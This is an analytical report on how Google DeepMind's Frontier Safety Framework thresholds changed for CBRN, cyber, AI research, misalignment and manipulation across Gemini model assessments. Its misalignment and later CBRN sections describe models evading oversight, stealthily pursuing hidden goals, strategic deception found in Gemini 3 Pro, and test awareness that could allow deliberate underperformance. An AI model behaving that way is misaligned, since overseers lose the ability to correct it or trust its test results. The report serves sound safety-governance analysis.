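*Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that Gemini 4 Carbon also went first to vetted defenders and scored 88.2 percent on SEC-bench Pro, a security benchmark. Google presented the model as better than its rivals on tests involving software vulnerabilities. The score suggests considerable skill, but there is no published way to convert it into expected harm. Carbon's wider release in November does not show that it is below the critical level either, because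 reaching that level would not have ruled out the release. Gemini 3.7 Flash is therefore the latest of these models that can be placed below the critical level with confidence.

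## Why did Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reach the CBRN alert threshold and Gemini 3 Pro not?

The cyber alert carried over from version 2.0 of the framework to version 3.0, but the CBRN alert did not. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the CBRN alert threshold in August 2025, and three months later Gemini 3 Pro was below it. In between, Google DeepMind had rewritten the critical level, changed its tests and built a new model, any of which could explain the difference. The company probably changed what it treated as a warning sign, and better evidence may also have contributed. The published results are strong evidence against the explanation that Gemini 3 Pro was below the threshold because it knew less.

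### The August finding and the November one

The August alert rested mainly on Deep Think's general capabilities and on the judgement of 15 experts that it gave substantial help with some stages of an attack. Google DeepMind's other evidence was mixed. Deep Think scored higher than any earlier Gemini model on multiple-choice biology and chemistry tests. Its answers to open-ended questions were often more detailed than those of earlier models and sometimes more accurate, but they did not consistently get an attacker past all the hardest steps. Outside testers had repeatedly found a similar weakness in earlier models, which could supply information and broad strategies but often failed to turn them into complete, reliable instructions. The company therefore could not rule out that Deep Think had reached the critical level.

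In November, Google DeepMind reported that "subsequent analysis" had confirmed that Deep Think was below the critical level. It added that "under the updated FSF" (the framework) Gemini 3 Pro had not reached even the alert threshold. It still kept CBRN mitigations for Gemini 3 Pro as a precaution.

The finding that Deep Think had not reached the critical level did not mean the August alert was a mistake, and the company never said it had withdrawn the alert.

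The November report also doesn't say which definition of the critical level the later analysis used. The order of its sentences suggests the old one, because it mentions the updated framework only when it turns to Gemini 3 Pro. In that case, Deep Think was below the same level that had caused concern in August, and the revision played no part in clearing it. If the company used the new definition instead, it may have cleared the model partly because the definition had changed. The report doesn't describe the analysis or its evidence, so readers can't exclude either possibility.

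### What the new definition widened and narrowed

The August definition of CBRN Uplift Level 1 comes from Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), and the November definition comes from its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025).

| | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives help | A "low-resourced actor" | "Low to medium resourced actors" | Wider |
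| Kind of help | Significant assistance with dual-use scientific protocols | Uplift in "reference scenarios" | Wider in some ways, narrower in others |
| Required result | A substantial increase in ability to cause a mass-casualty event | "Additional expected harm at severe scale" | Probably narrower for rare or unlikely attacks |
| Baseline | No generative AI | No generative AI | None |

Version 3.0 widened the level most clearly by counting help to a broader range of people. A model that was of little use to a lone amateur but very useful to a moderately funded group could have stayed below the old level, but might reach the new one.

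The change from protocols to scenarios is harder to classify. A reference scenario can cover an attack from beginning to end, so it can include help unrelated to laboratory procedures. But the company chooses the scenarios, and a model's help with some other kind of attack doesn't count until the company adds a scenario for it. For Gemini 3 Pro, the company drew its scenarios from public literature, case studies, expert surveys and its staff's judgement. It used rough estimates of harm to decide which mattered most, and said it would keep looking for more.

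The largest change is in the required result. Under the old definition, a model had to increase an attacker's ability, whether or not anyone was likely to use that ability. Expected harm, as in the new cyber definition, also depends on how many people try and how often they succeed. As an invented example, suppose ten poorly resourced groups attempt an attack over some period, a successful attack kills 1,000 people, and a model raises each group's chance of success from 0.01 to 0.1 percent. Each group's ability has increased tenfold, which sounds substantial. Expected deaths have risen from 1 to 10, and nine additional expected deaths might not count as harm at severe scale.

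If the example also includes ten better-funded groups whose chance of success rises from 2 to 4 percent, their ability only doubles, but expected deaths among their targets rise from 200 to 400. Including more actors can therefore outweigh the stricter requirement about results, so it is impossible to tell from the wording alone whether the new level is easier or harder to reach.

The phrase "additional expected harm at severe scale" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the added harm must itself be severe, as in the calculation above, or that any added risk of a severe event counts, even a very small one. Google DeepMind seems to use the stricter reading, since it found that Gemini 3 Pro would save people time but judged this insufficient to produce additional expected harm at severe scale. It hasn't published how much uplift would be enough.

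The change had a reasonable justification. In version 2.0, the company wrote that it had chosen its critical levels to be conservative, and that it wasn't clear how far they would translate into real-world harm. Levels set that way should produce some false alarms. Version 3.0 no longer contains that caveat, and the company described the updated framework as "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm". However, the assessment now depends on highly uncertain estimates of how often people will attempt attacks and how many people they would kill.

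### Was Gemini 3 Pro less capable?

If Gemini 3 Pro had been weaker than Deep Think at the relevant science, that would be enough to explain the result without the new definition or the new tests. Gemini 3 Pro was a new generation, but as a standard model it might still have fallen behind the specialised Deep Think, which was far ahead of the ordinary Gemini 2.5 model. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, Deep Think scored 34.8 percent without tools, compared with 21.6 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

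Scores on the tests most relevant to the CBRN threshold give no sign that Gemini 3 Pro had less biological knowledge than Deep Think. Gemini 3 Pro did significantly better on LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical biology research, and the company singled out its gain on the part about planning DNA cloning. Its score on another test, about solving problems in virology laboratories, showed no statistically significant change.

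Gemini 3 Pro's general abilities were at least comparable to Deep Think's. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks on which a score of 1 matches a human reference solution, Google DeepMind reported an average of 0.96 for Deep Think and 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. Such a small difference may mean little, because the company left out two of the benchmark's seven tasks when it tested Deep Think. General capability was one of the two main reasons for Deep Think's August alert, and it would have pushed Gemini 3 Pro towards an alert if the company had given it the same weight in November.

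The two models may have had different amounts of time to reason. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists Deep Think as an optional mode of the new model, but the CBRN chapter of the November report doesn't say whether the testers switched it on. If they left it off, only Gemini 2.5 Deep Think was using extra reasoning.

The February 2026 assessment of Gemini 3.1 Pro largely deals with that objection. Google DeepMind ran the full CBRN evaluation in Deep Think mode, and the model still fell below the alert threshold. By then the company's extended-reasoning systems were much stronger than in August. Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 48.4 percent on Humanity's Last Exam without tools, according to thezvi, who complained that Google had released it without any safety results. Gemini 3.1 Pro in Deep Think mode scored 1.27 on RE-Bench.

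Ability alone could explain the missing alert only if two successive models got worse at weapons-related science while improving at almost everything else the company measured. This is possible, because a stronger model can still be worse at a particular task, and the two Deep Think systems may work differently despite the shared name.

### What the new evidence added

Google DeepMind had more evidence in November than in August, and some of it was better. In August, the experts disagreed about how likely an attack was to succeed without the model, which makes an estimate of the model's contribution unreliable. For Gemini 3 Pro, the company divided each scenario into stages and briefly summarized what an internet user could find at each stage. The experts then tried to get something more useful than the summary from the model. This gave them a common baseline, although a summary may miss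 things a persistent searcher would find.

In August, the company's own open-ended questions left out chemical threats, which it relied on outside testers to cover. Coverage was broader in November, when the experts' scenarios included all four CBRN domains.

In tests, the model provided little additional help. In biology, chemistry and radiology, it mostly saved time by pulling together public information, and its answers lacked the detail and correct sequence of steps an attacker would need. Its answers about nuclear threats were generally accurate and usable but offered little that was not already on the web. Outside testers of chemical and biological risks reported that the model might save trained people time, while people with less training gained very little and were sometimes worse off. Other outside testers rated the radiological and nuclear risk "moderate", the second-lowest of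 four grades.

These findings are more convincing because they agree. However, the company gave neither the number of experts in the November exercise nor their scores, whereas in August it had at least disclosed the size of the panel. Readers can't tell whether a different panel, or one given stricter instructions about what to count, would have reached the August conclusion again.

The company also used early results from a laboratory trial, the only evidence in either assessment that came from people doing physical work. Panoplia Laboratories, an outside organisation, ran the trial, and the Frontier Model Forum coordinated and partly funded it. Novices worked on a biological threat scenario either with language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, or with only the internet. They were assigned at random, so the two groups should have been similar in other respects, and a large enough difference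 in their results would be due to the models.

Such a trial addresses the greatest weakness of written tests by measuring whether a model's explanations help people do laboratory work. This work depends partly on tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practice and find difficult to put into words, so a beginner may fail even with an excellent explanation.

Google DeepMind called the preliminary results useful but gave no figures in its November report. It listed the trial among the sources that showed no evidence of dangerous uplift from Gemini 3 Pro, which suggests that the novices with AI did not do dramatically better. Without the number of participants or a margin of error, readers can't tell whether the trial found little effect or was too small to detect a moderate one.

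Even a precise result would answer only part of the question, because the trial covered novices and one biological scenario, while the new definition also includes people with moderate resources and the other kinds of CBRN threat. The trial also used an older Gemini model that had never reached the CBRN alert threshold.

More importantly, the trial can't explain why the company treated Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro differently, because the results came from an earlier Gemini model. If the results convinced the company that good written answers help beginners less than it had feared, they would be an equally good reason to worry less about both models. Better evidence may well be why the company could later place Deep Think below the critical level. But it would explain the missing alert for Gemini 3 Pro only if Deep Think would also have lost its alert on the same evidence.

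### How the standard for an alert seems to have changed

Separating the effect of the framework changes from the effect of the model would require assessing both models under both versions of the framework. Google DeepMind reported two of those four results.

| | Alert threshold under version 2.0 | Alert threshold under version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Reached | Not reported |
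| Gemini 3 Pro | Not reported | Not reached |

The revision made no difference if Gemini 3 Pro would also have been below the old threshold, but it would be enough to explain the reversal if Deep Think would have been below the new one. The company's remark about "the updated FSF" suggests that the new rules mattered, but it doesn't show that the result would have been different without them.

Of the three models Deep Think, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, only Deep Think reached the alert threshold, although the company described the information from Gemini 3.1 Pro in stronger terms. In August 2025, it reported that outside testers had found Deep Think's technical help "sometimes actionable", meaning usable in practice. In November, it called the information from Gemini 3 Pro accurate and "occasionally actionable". In February 2026, it called the information from Gemini 3.1 Pro "highly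 accurate and actionable".

The two later models stayed below the threshold because their instructions lacked novelty and completeness. Google DeepMind wrote that Gemini 3.1 Pro still did not give novel or sufficiently complete instructions for critical stages. Deep Think also had gaps at the critical steps, but the company had declared an alert because the model gave substantial help with some stages. By November, the company seems to have given less weight to strong help with part of an attack and more to whether the help was complete enough to change the outcome. That fits the move from ability to expected harm, since an attacker who completes only four of five stages causes no mass casualties.

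The next CBRN alert, in August 2026, is consistent with this. Google DeepMind reported that experts found only a modest average gain from Gemini 3.7 Flash over the web. But some experts obtained accurate and usable information for the whole course of an attack in both scenarios they tested, so the company declared that the model had reached the alert threshold. It placed the model below the critical level because the average scores were modest and the experts had to steer the model explicitly to get certain details.

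The help that set off the 2025 alert was substantial but covered only some stages, while the help that set off the 2026 alert was modest on average but covered all stages for some experts. Compared with the old approach, the new one may therefore produce a later alert for a model with excellent but patchy knowledge and an earlier alert for a model with broader but shallower knowledge, so Google DeepMind did not simply make the threshold harder to reach. The 2026 alert also shows that the threshold could be reached under the new definition, because version 3.1 kept version 3.0's wording of the critical level.

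This account relies on short summaries, and other readings are possible. The minimal uplift that experts found in Gemini 3 Pro might not have met the old standard either. The alert threshold is unpublished, so outsiders have to infer it from the cases in which the company said a model had reached it.

### The tracked level added in April 2026

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) added a tracked capability level for CBRN, below the critical one. A model reaches the tracked level if it gives low to medium resourced actors enough uplift in the reference scenarios to create a material risk of attacks that could cause significant but not severe harm. The GovAI member's commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the two levels very similar. The main difference is the amount of harm, but the framework doesn't define the line between significant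 and severe harm, even in its new glossary.

The addition still matters because, under version 3.0, a model that made smaller attacks more likely without much affecting the risk of a severe one would not have reached any CBRN level. The old definition also excluded such attacks because it required a mass-casualty event. Before external release, a model at the tracked level now needs an assessment of the risk that remains after safeguards, but not a safety case.

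The tracked level may not restore the earlier warning that Deep Think received. An alert threshold is a forecast, while the tracked level describes what a model can already do and concerns smaller harms. The company defines alert thresholds only for critical levels, so the tracked level has no advance warning of its own, although the company tests how close a model is to it.

The tracked level could still work as an early warning if models usually reached it before the critical level's alert threshold. But Gemini 3.7 Flash reached that alert threshold, while the company ruled out the tracked level "with reasonable confidence". The framework would lead a reader to expect the opposite order, since the company puts the tracked level at a lower capability than the critical level and its alert thresholds only "marginally earlier" than critical levels.

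Google DeepMind may require stronger evidence for a level than for an alert. If some experts can extract dangerous information by steering the model, that is a reason to expect trouble soon, but it doesn't show that a typical attacker could do the same today. The company may also have used different scenarios for the tracked level, and a model could be better at explaining one kind of attack than another.

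Neither possibility fully answers the question. To justify ruling out the tracked level, Google DeepMind wrote that the model lacked the expert knowledge and usable detail needed to complete the attacks the company had prioritised. In the same table, it wrote that some experts had obtained usable information for the entire course of both tested attacks. Both statements can be true if the model lacked the knowledge to provide that information without expert guidance, but the company doesn't say this explicitly.

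For this model, the alert threshold gave the earlier warning, and the tracked level added nothing to it. The tracked level may be more useful for a model that helps mainly with smaller attacks. The published findings don't show whether Deep Think would have reached the tracked level.

### Where later models stand

The table lists the CBRN findings in order. Gemini 3.6 Flash had no full CBRN assessment of its own, and the company inferred its status from that of Gemini 3.1 Pro.

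| Date | Model | Alert threshold | Critical level | Tracked level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Reached | Undecided, later ruled out | Did not exist |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Not reached | Not reached | Did not exist |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Deep Think mode | Not reached | Not reached | Did not exist |
| July 2026 | Gemini 3.6 Flash | No separate finding | Judged unlikely | Not mentioned |
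| August 2026 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Reached | Ruled out with reasonable confidence | Ruled out with reasonable confidence |

On 21 July, Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 3.6 Flash was not materially more capable than Gemini 3.1 Pro in the areas the framework covers, but it still strengthened the newer model's CBRN safeguards. Gemini 3.7 Flash, which the company built on Gemini 3.6 Flash, had reached the alert threshold by 13 August. Its scores on general biology tests were somewhat higher. On LABBench2, a set of realistic research tasks, it scored 82.1 percent, up from 76.1 percent. On the harder part of BioMysteryBench, which tests reasoning about biological data, it scored 43.5 percent, up from 41.2 percent.

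Gemini 3.6 Flash may already have been close to the threshold, or the full assessment of its successor may have revealed abilities that a comparison with an older model would miss. Either way, the safety buffer worked as intended. Gemini 3.1 Pro was below the threshold in February, and six months later the company found that its successor had passed the threshold but had not reached the critical level.

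These findings also depend on the models trying their best in tests. Google DeepMind noted that Gemini 3.7 Flash could recognise when it was in a test environment. A model that recognises a test could in principle give deliberately poor answers, which would make a result below a threshold less reassuring. The company gave no sign that this had happened in the CBRN tests. The CBRN chapter of its October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon has a separate part on test awareness and deliberate underperformance, alongside assessments of the critical and tracked levels. Gemini 3.7 Flash is the latest model that can be placed below both CBRN levels with confidence.

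## Did the rules also change where no alert had been reported?

The rules also changed in domains with no reported alert, though unevenly. In September 2025, Google DeepMind rewrote its critical levels for cyber and CBRN, the two domains where models had reached alert thresholds. In machine learning research, where it had reported no alert, it removed a numerical example from one definition. In April 2026, it did not change the wording of the cyber and CBRN critical levels, but it reorganised the misalignment domain, which also had no reported alert.

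The domains without alerts can serve as a comparison group. Changes only to definitions that models had come close to meeting would suggest that the company was adjusting the rules to fit its models. Changes in every domain would point to a general rewrite. The comparison is rough because there are only five domains, and they differ in other ways besides whether an alert was reported.

### Machine learning research

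Google DeepMind has several worries about models that speed up AI research, besides the pace of progress. Malicious groups could use them to build dangerous systems, an untrustworthy model could secretly sabotage the research it helps with, and economic power could become concentrated. The framework has two critical levels for this domain. A model reaches the automation level if it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost. It reaches the acceleration level if people have used it to make AI progress much faster.

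Version 2.0 gave twice the 2020–2024 rate as an example of how much faster. In version 3.0, Google DeepMind wrote only "substantially accelerating from historical rates". The earlier example gave outsiders a multiple and a fixed period to argue from. Without the period, the baseline can shift. If progress had already sped up to 1.5 times its 2020–2024 pace, a doubling from there would mean three times the 2020–2024 pace. The new wording could also be stricter, since an increase of 50 percent might now count as substantial. In cyber, the company similarly dropped the tenfold reduction in costs, so on this point it treated a domain with an alert and a domain without one alike.

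The company measures progress towards both levels with RE-Bench, the research tasks on which a human solution scores 1. Each task would take a person several hours. A model gets 16 two-hour attempts at each task, and on most tasks only the best result counts. On one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro cut the running time of a training script from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human solution.

Between August 2025 and February 2026, the average score rose from 0.96 (Gemini 2.5 Deep Think) to 1.04 (Gemini 3 Pro) and then 1.27 (Gemini 3.1 Pro). A model that scores above 1 can still be far from replacing a researcher, because the tasks cover only a narrow part of the job. Google DeepMind used that narrowness in its November report to argue that a model with low scores on these tasks is unlikely to speed up AI research much. The argument is weaker once the average score is above that of the human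 solutions.

The alert threshold is unpublished, as in the other domains. Google DeepMind described Gemini 3 Pro as "substantially below" it in November, and Gemini 3.1 Pro only as below it in February. If the threshold is a fixed average score, it must be higher than 1.27, but outsiders can't tell by how much. Under version 3.0, the company could also base this alert on internal information about how much AI was speeding up its own research. This was sensible because few groups are likely to put much more effort into AI research than Google does, whereas attackers may work harder than the company's testers to get dangerous help from a model.

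Google DeepMind did not change either definition in version 3.1. Its next full assessment, of Gemini 3.7 Flash in August 2026, gave no RE-Bench average. Google DeepMind wrote instead that the model could complete individual coding tasks but needed people to connect them into a full research project. It placed the model below the alert threshold.

Three weeks earlier, the company had relied on Gemini 3.1 Pro's assessment to release Gemini 3.6 Flash, having found no material increase in the abilities the framework covers. But the same model card reports that Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 63.9 percent on MLE-Bench, a test of machine learning engineering, compared with 42.6 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Engineering is only part of research, and the result for Gemini 3.7 Flash suggests that the company was right about Gemini 3.6 Flash. Still, a score 50 percent higher seems to warrant a new assessment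 of this domain, and the company did not explain why it considered the increase immaterial.

### Misalignment

Version 3.0 had two exploratory critical levels for misalignment. A model would reach the first if it understood its situation and could evade basic oversight well enough that, without extra safeguards, the company could not rule out the model significantly undermining human control. It would reach the second if that risk remained even when its outputs, including its written reasoning, were monitored. The company called this part of the framework "illustrative only" and attached no release conditions to either level.

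It tests two abilities in this domain. Situational awareness means working out and using facts about the setting the model is running in. Stealth means pursuing a hidden goal without being caught. The company's researchers have argued that, to cause severe harm, a model would need only basic situational awareness but would have to be as stealthy as the best humans.

Gemini 3 Pro solved 3 of 11 situational-awareness challenges and 1 of 4 stealth challenges. Three months later, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded almost every time on three situational-awareness challenges that no earlier model had solved consistently. It was inconsistent on the others and about as good as Gemini 3 Pro at stealth, so the company placed it below the alert threshold. The striking gains were in situational awareness, for which the researchers had set a lower bar than for stealth.

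Two months after publishing those results, Google DeepMind turned the first critical level into a tracked capability level for stealth and situational awareness. The definition is almost identical (a model must now "discover" relevant details of its setting instead of "work out" the details). A model should therefore reach the level at about the same point as before, but the consequences of reaching it are different.

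| | First exploratory level, version 3.0 | Tracked level, version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Severe | Significant but not severe |
| Condition for release | None | Acceptable remaining risk |
| Use inside Google | Monitoring suggested for high-stakes uses | Regular risk assessments, with safeguards if needed |
| Alert threshold | Yes, though unpublished | None defined |

The new level is more binding because, under version 3.1, Google DeepMind must judge the remaining risk acceptable before releasing a model at this level or using it internally for high-risk work, such as automating AI research. It can base that judgement on safeguards or on a finding that the model is very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous.

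That second justification could be hard to support. Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in limited circumstances. The company's experts thought this was very unlikely to cause severe harm because the model wasn't good enough at stealth and situational awareness. A model at the tracked level would have both abilities, so the company could no longer rely on that reasoning.

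But the company also moved the risk from the critical tier down to the tracked tier. It had said this ability could lead to severe harm, yet it now requires no safety case for a model that has it. The change also removed the alert threshold that gave early warning, because the company defines those only for critical levels. In February it could report that a model was below the misalignment alert threshold, but since April its formal findings cover only whether a model has reached the tracked level.

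Version 3.1 has no direct replacement for the second exploratory level. It instead covers severe misalignment risks through the critical levels for machine learning research, an approach the company had already described as more mature. Those levels depend on how much a model can contribute to research, and a model could be very good at evading monitors without being able to automate a research team or greatly speed up AI progress. Such a model might have reached the old second level but would not reach any critical level now. The practical loss is limited because the only response listed for the old level was future research.

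Gemini 3.7 Flash was better than Gemini 3.1 Pro at situational awareness and similar at stealth. It could not get around the restrictions in its tests, and Google DeepMind placed it below the tracked level. Google DeepMind (2026) later wrote in a model card for its audio models that Gemini 3.1 Pro had not reached any tracked level either, but its published assessment of that model predates those levels. The claim is easy to accept for misalignment, because the model had been below the alert threshold for a nearly identical definition.

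### Harmful manipulation

Google DeepMind added the manipulation domain in version 3.0, so there was no earlier critical level to loosen. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, presented the addition as putting the company's earlier research on AI manipulation into practice. The new level uses the same standard of expected harm as the revised cyber and CBRN definitions.

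To test Gemini 3 Pro, the company ran an online study with 610 people in the UK. Some talked to a chatbot that had instructions to persuade them and manipulative techniques it could use. The others read flashcards with common arguments for or against a position. The researchers recorded people's opinions before and after, and checked whether they were willing to sign a petition or donate to a related cause.

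On most measures, Gemini 3 Pro changed people's views or behaviour more than the flashcards did. It used manipulative language more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the two models showed no statistically significant difference in persuasiveness. Its largest effect on beliefs was an odds ratio of 3.6, the same maximum as Gemini 3.1 Pro's in February. For example, if 20 percent of people who read the flashcards had changed their minds, an odds ratio of 3.6 would mean that about 47 percent of those who used the chatbot did. That is a large effect for a conversation, but a change of opinion in a study is much less serious than severe harm. The company placed both models below the alert threshold.

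In version 3.1 the company kept the definition and raised the recommended security for model weights, as it did for cyber and CBRN. In August it found that Gemini 3.7 Flash could influence people in one-to-one conversations but was below the alert threshold. It also warned that tests may understate what a model can do and that attackers could use a model on a large scale.

In September, the company relied on these results for its next model, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), a model card. However, they can't be extended to the Gemini 4 models. In August, Gemini 3.7 Flash stayed below the machine learning research threshold because it could not carry a project through on its own, but in October Kavukcuoglu advertised Gemini 4 Carbon for its "long horizon capabilities", meaning its ability to do long tasks with many steps.

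### What the comparison supports

| Domain | Alert before version 3.0 | Change in version 3.0 | Change in version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Yes | One level redefined, one dropped | Definition kept |
| CBRN | Yes | Level redefined | Definition kept, tracked level added |
| Machine learning research | None reported | Numerical example dropped | Definitions kept |
| Misalignment | None reported | Still exploratory | One level moved down a tier, one dropped |
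| Harmful manipulation | Domain did not exist | Level added | Definition kept |

The September revision somewhat supports the suspicion that alerts led to easier rules. The company replaced the basic test for a critical level in cyber and CBRN, where models had reached alert thresholds. It changed the acceleration level in machine learning research much less.

Another possible explanation is that the company chose the expected-harm standard for misuse, regardless of how its models had scored. In version 3.0, the standard applies to every domain that concerns deliberate misuse, including harmful manipulation, where no alert had been reported. It doesn't apply to machine learning research or misalignment. The company wrote that the threats from automated research were too abstract and too new to estimate in numbers. This explains part of the difference, though its estimates of CBRN harm are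 also highly uncertain.

An outsider can't use the September changes to distinguish between these explanations. Models had reached the alert threshold in both of the older misuse domains, so there was no older misuse domain without an alert to compare them with and see whether the alerts mattered.

By April 2026, no alert had ever been reported for harmful manipulation. Cyber alerts were continuing, while the last two full assessments had found no CBRN alert. Google DeepMind kept the wording of all three critical levels and raised the recommended security for each by the same amount. The new tracked level for CBRN added a requirement. Nothing in version 3.1's misuse definitions suggests that the company was relaxing them where its models were closest to the critical levels.

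April's largest change to an existing definition was in misalignment, a domain with no alert, which counts against the idea that the company rewrote rules only after models reached a threshold. But Gemini 3.1 Pro had just made marked gains in that domain, so the company still had new results it could have been reacting to. The change would be an unlikely way to avoid awkward findings, though, because it kept the definition nearly intact and attached conditions to a level that previously had none.

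## Can Google DeepMind move an alert threshold once a model has reached it?

Google DeepMind can move an alert threshold after a model reaches it if the company judges that the model's risks are acceptable and that the model is still far from the critical level. Version 3.1 of its framework introduced this option in April 2026. Earlier versions allowed changes only when fast progress had made the safety buffer inadequate, which would normally call for an earlier warning. The new option allows a later one. The model cards for Gemini 3.5, 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash record no such change, but the company could make one without outsiders noticing.

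### How the company first sized the buffer

In version 1.0, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). It planned to choose early-warning tests that it was confident a model would pass before coming within either interval of a critical level. Passing such a test means the model has more of the dangerous ability.

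Compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model. Effective compute combines compute, model size, the amount of training data and improvements in algorithms into one number, using scaling laws that describe how a model's performance depends on its training resources. If a laboratory finds a training method that is twice as efficient, its effective compute rises even with the same number of chips. The company roughly estimated that a sixfold increase in effective compute would correspond to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large.

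The buffer was the same size as the interval between tests because a model just below the alert threshold could grow sixfold before its next test. To give warning in time, the threshold therefore had to be no higher than one-sixth of the critical level.

This was still a forecast, because nobody knows in advance how much effective compute a model will need to reach a critical level. Effective compute also measures general performance, and a particular dangerous skill could improve faster than that.

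### An invented example

Suppose a model reaches the critical level at 36 units of effective compute, and the company tests its models at every sixfold increase. These numbers are invented, and no one knows where real critical levels fall on such a scale.

| Alert threshold | Tests | A model just below the threshold | Next test, at the latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Every sixfold increase | 5.9 | 35.4, just before the critical level |
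| 30 | Every sixfold increase | 29 | 174, far beyond the critical level |
| 30 | Every 1.2-fold increase | 29 | 34.8, just before the critical level |

With the threshold at 6, the company retests before its models reach the critical level of 36. If it moves the threshold to 30 and changes nothing else, its models could reach almost five times the critical level before the next test. To keep the original protection, it would have to test at every 1.2-fold increase (36 divided by 30), about ten times as often.

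A higher threshold would be safe without extra tests if the company learned that the critical level was further away than it had thought. If new evidence put that level at 180 units, an alert at 30 would again leave room for sixfold growth. But if models progressed faster and grew ninefold between tests, the company would have to lower the original threshold from 6 to 4.

A model can also seem far from the critical level and still be too close, because the distance has to be judged against how much models improve between tests. A model at 10 units would have to grow 3.6-fold to reach the critical level of 36, but if models are tested at every sixfold increase, the next test might not come until 60.

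Actual testing is less mechanical than this. In February 2026, Google DeepMind wrote that it tested models at "a fixed cadence", which it did not specify, and whenever it detected a significant jump in capability. Under version 3.1, it also compares new versions of a model with the last one it fully assessed, and it may run lighter early-warning tests. With these checks, the company could catch a fast-improving model well before 174 units, if it recognises that the improvement matters.

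### How the rules for adjustment changed

| Version | When the company tests | When it may move a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Aims for every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning | No explicit rule |
| 2.0 | "Regularly", and when a model may show an exceptional increase in capability | If progress makes the buffer inadequate |
| 3.0 | For a new frontier model's first outside release, and after material increases in capability | Same as version 2.0 |
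| 3.1 | Similar, with an extra condition for repeating a full assessment | Same, and also after an alert if risk is acceptable and the model is distant from the critical level |

In version 2.0, Google DeepMind dropped the figures for the size of the buffer and the interval between tests, so outsiders could no longer compare the two. The company could now test more often or adjust the alert threshold if the rate of progress suggested that the buffer was "no longer adequate". It did not specify which way the threshold would move, but the obvious remedy for a buffer that has become too small is an earlier alert.

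Version 2.0 had a separate rule for a model that reached an alert threshold while still "quite distant" from the critical level. In that case, Google DeepMind might add assessments to show when the model needed stronger safeguards. The company kept both rules almost word for word in version 3.0.

In version 3.1, Google DeepMind kept the rule about fast progress but replaced the sentence about further assessments with a statement that the response to an alert may include "updating the alert threshold to ensure the safety buffer remains appropriate". The company did not say that updating means raising the threshold, but lowering it would make little sense when a model has already crossed it and is still far from danger.

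The same situation could therefore lead to more testing under the old rule and a later warning under the new one. The company can still test more often and raise the threshold, and in the invented example it would have to do both. But version 3.1 does not require it to test more often after raising a threshold.

Version 1.0 already allowed Google DeepMind to introduce a more precise test if a model reached the early-warning threshold before suitable safeguards were ready. A better test can justify a smaller buffer if it shows more accurately how far the model is from the critical level. Under the 2026 rule, the company must also judge the model's risks acceptable before it moves the threshold, which the older rule on models far from the critical level did not require.

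The two conditions are hard to reconcile with the company's description of alert thresholds as only "marginally earlier" than critical levels. A model that reaches a well-placed threshold should be close to the critical level, and the company could not honestly call it distant. On that reading, the new option would justify raising a threshold only if it turned out to be too low.

Version 3.1 also made the interval between full assessments depend more on judgement. Under version 3.0, Google DeepMind would reassess a later version of a model if it had meaningful new capabilities or performed materially better. Now the improvement must also be one that could materially undermine the company's reasons for considering the risk acceptable. This avoids repeating expensive tests after harmless improvements, but it makes the necessary buffer harder to calculate, because the timing of the next full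 assessment depends partly on what the company already believes about the risk.

The change log for version 3.1 mentions "more detail" on risk management but doesn't list the new option. The GovAI member's commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, also leaves it out of its list of changes. The company included the option in both the main text and the glossary, but it would be easy to miss without comparing the versions line by line.

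### The case for resetting a threshold

Once every new model sets off an alert, the alert gives little information about any of them. Google DeepMind has reported cyber alerts since Gemini 2.5 Pro, but an alert alone does not show whether a model is slightly above the threshold or just short of the critical level. If solving four hard hacking challenges were enough for an alert, a model that solved five would get the same result as one that solved all twelve.

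A threshold may also need replacing when its test has become too easy, as the old cyber challenges had by the time of Gemini 3 Pro.

A higher threshold could also lead the company to act again. In the glossary of version 3.1, it describes response plans as something it puts in place when a model reaches "a new alert threshold". That definition does not clearly call for a new plan when a model reaches a threshold that its predecessors also reached, but it would call for one if the model set off a second alert at a higher level.

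The danger is that the company keeps raising the threshold as its models improve. In the invented example, suppose a model at 8 units sets off the original alert at 6. The company judges that the model is still far from 36 and moves the threshold to 12. The next model reaches 14, so the company moves the threshold to 20. Another reaches 22, and the company moves it to 30. Each step may look modest beside the last, but together they shrink the buffer from sixfold to 1.2-fold.

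The requirement that the model be distant from the critical level should eventually stop Google DeepMind from moving the threshold. But version 3.1 gives no number for "distant", and the company itself judges whether a model meets the requirement. It also doesn't say who must approve a change of threshold. The GovAI member's commentary criticises the framework more generally for relying on internal judgement with limited accountability to outsiders.

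An alert threshold can also remain useful after many models have reached it. Google DeepMind cited earlier alerts as its reason for running extra cyber tests on Gemini 3.5 Flash, and again for Gemini 3.6 Flash in July. If it had raised the threshold above the earlier models and treated their alerts as cancelled, it would have lost that reason for extra testing.

Instead of moving the threshold, Google DeepMind could keep it and add a higher one. The old alert would still lead to extra tests, while the new one would show when a model had come much closer to the critical level. Using two thresholds would be more complicated than using one, but it would lose less information.

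### Could outsiders detect a reset?

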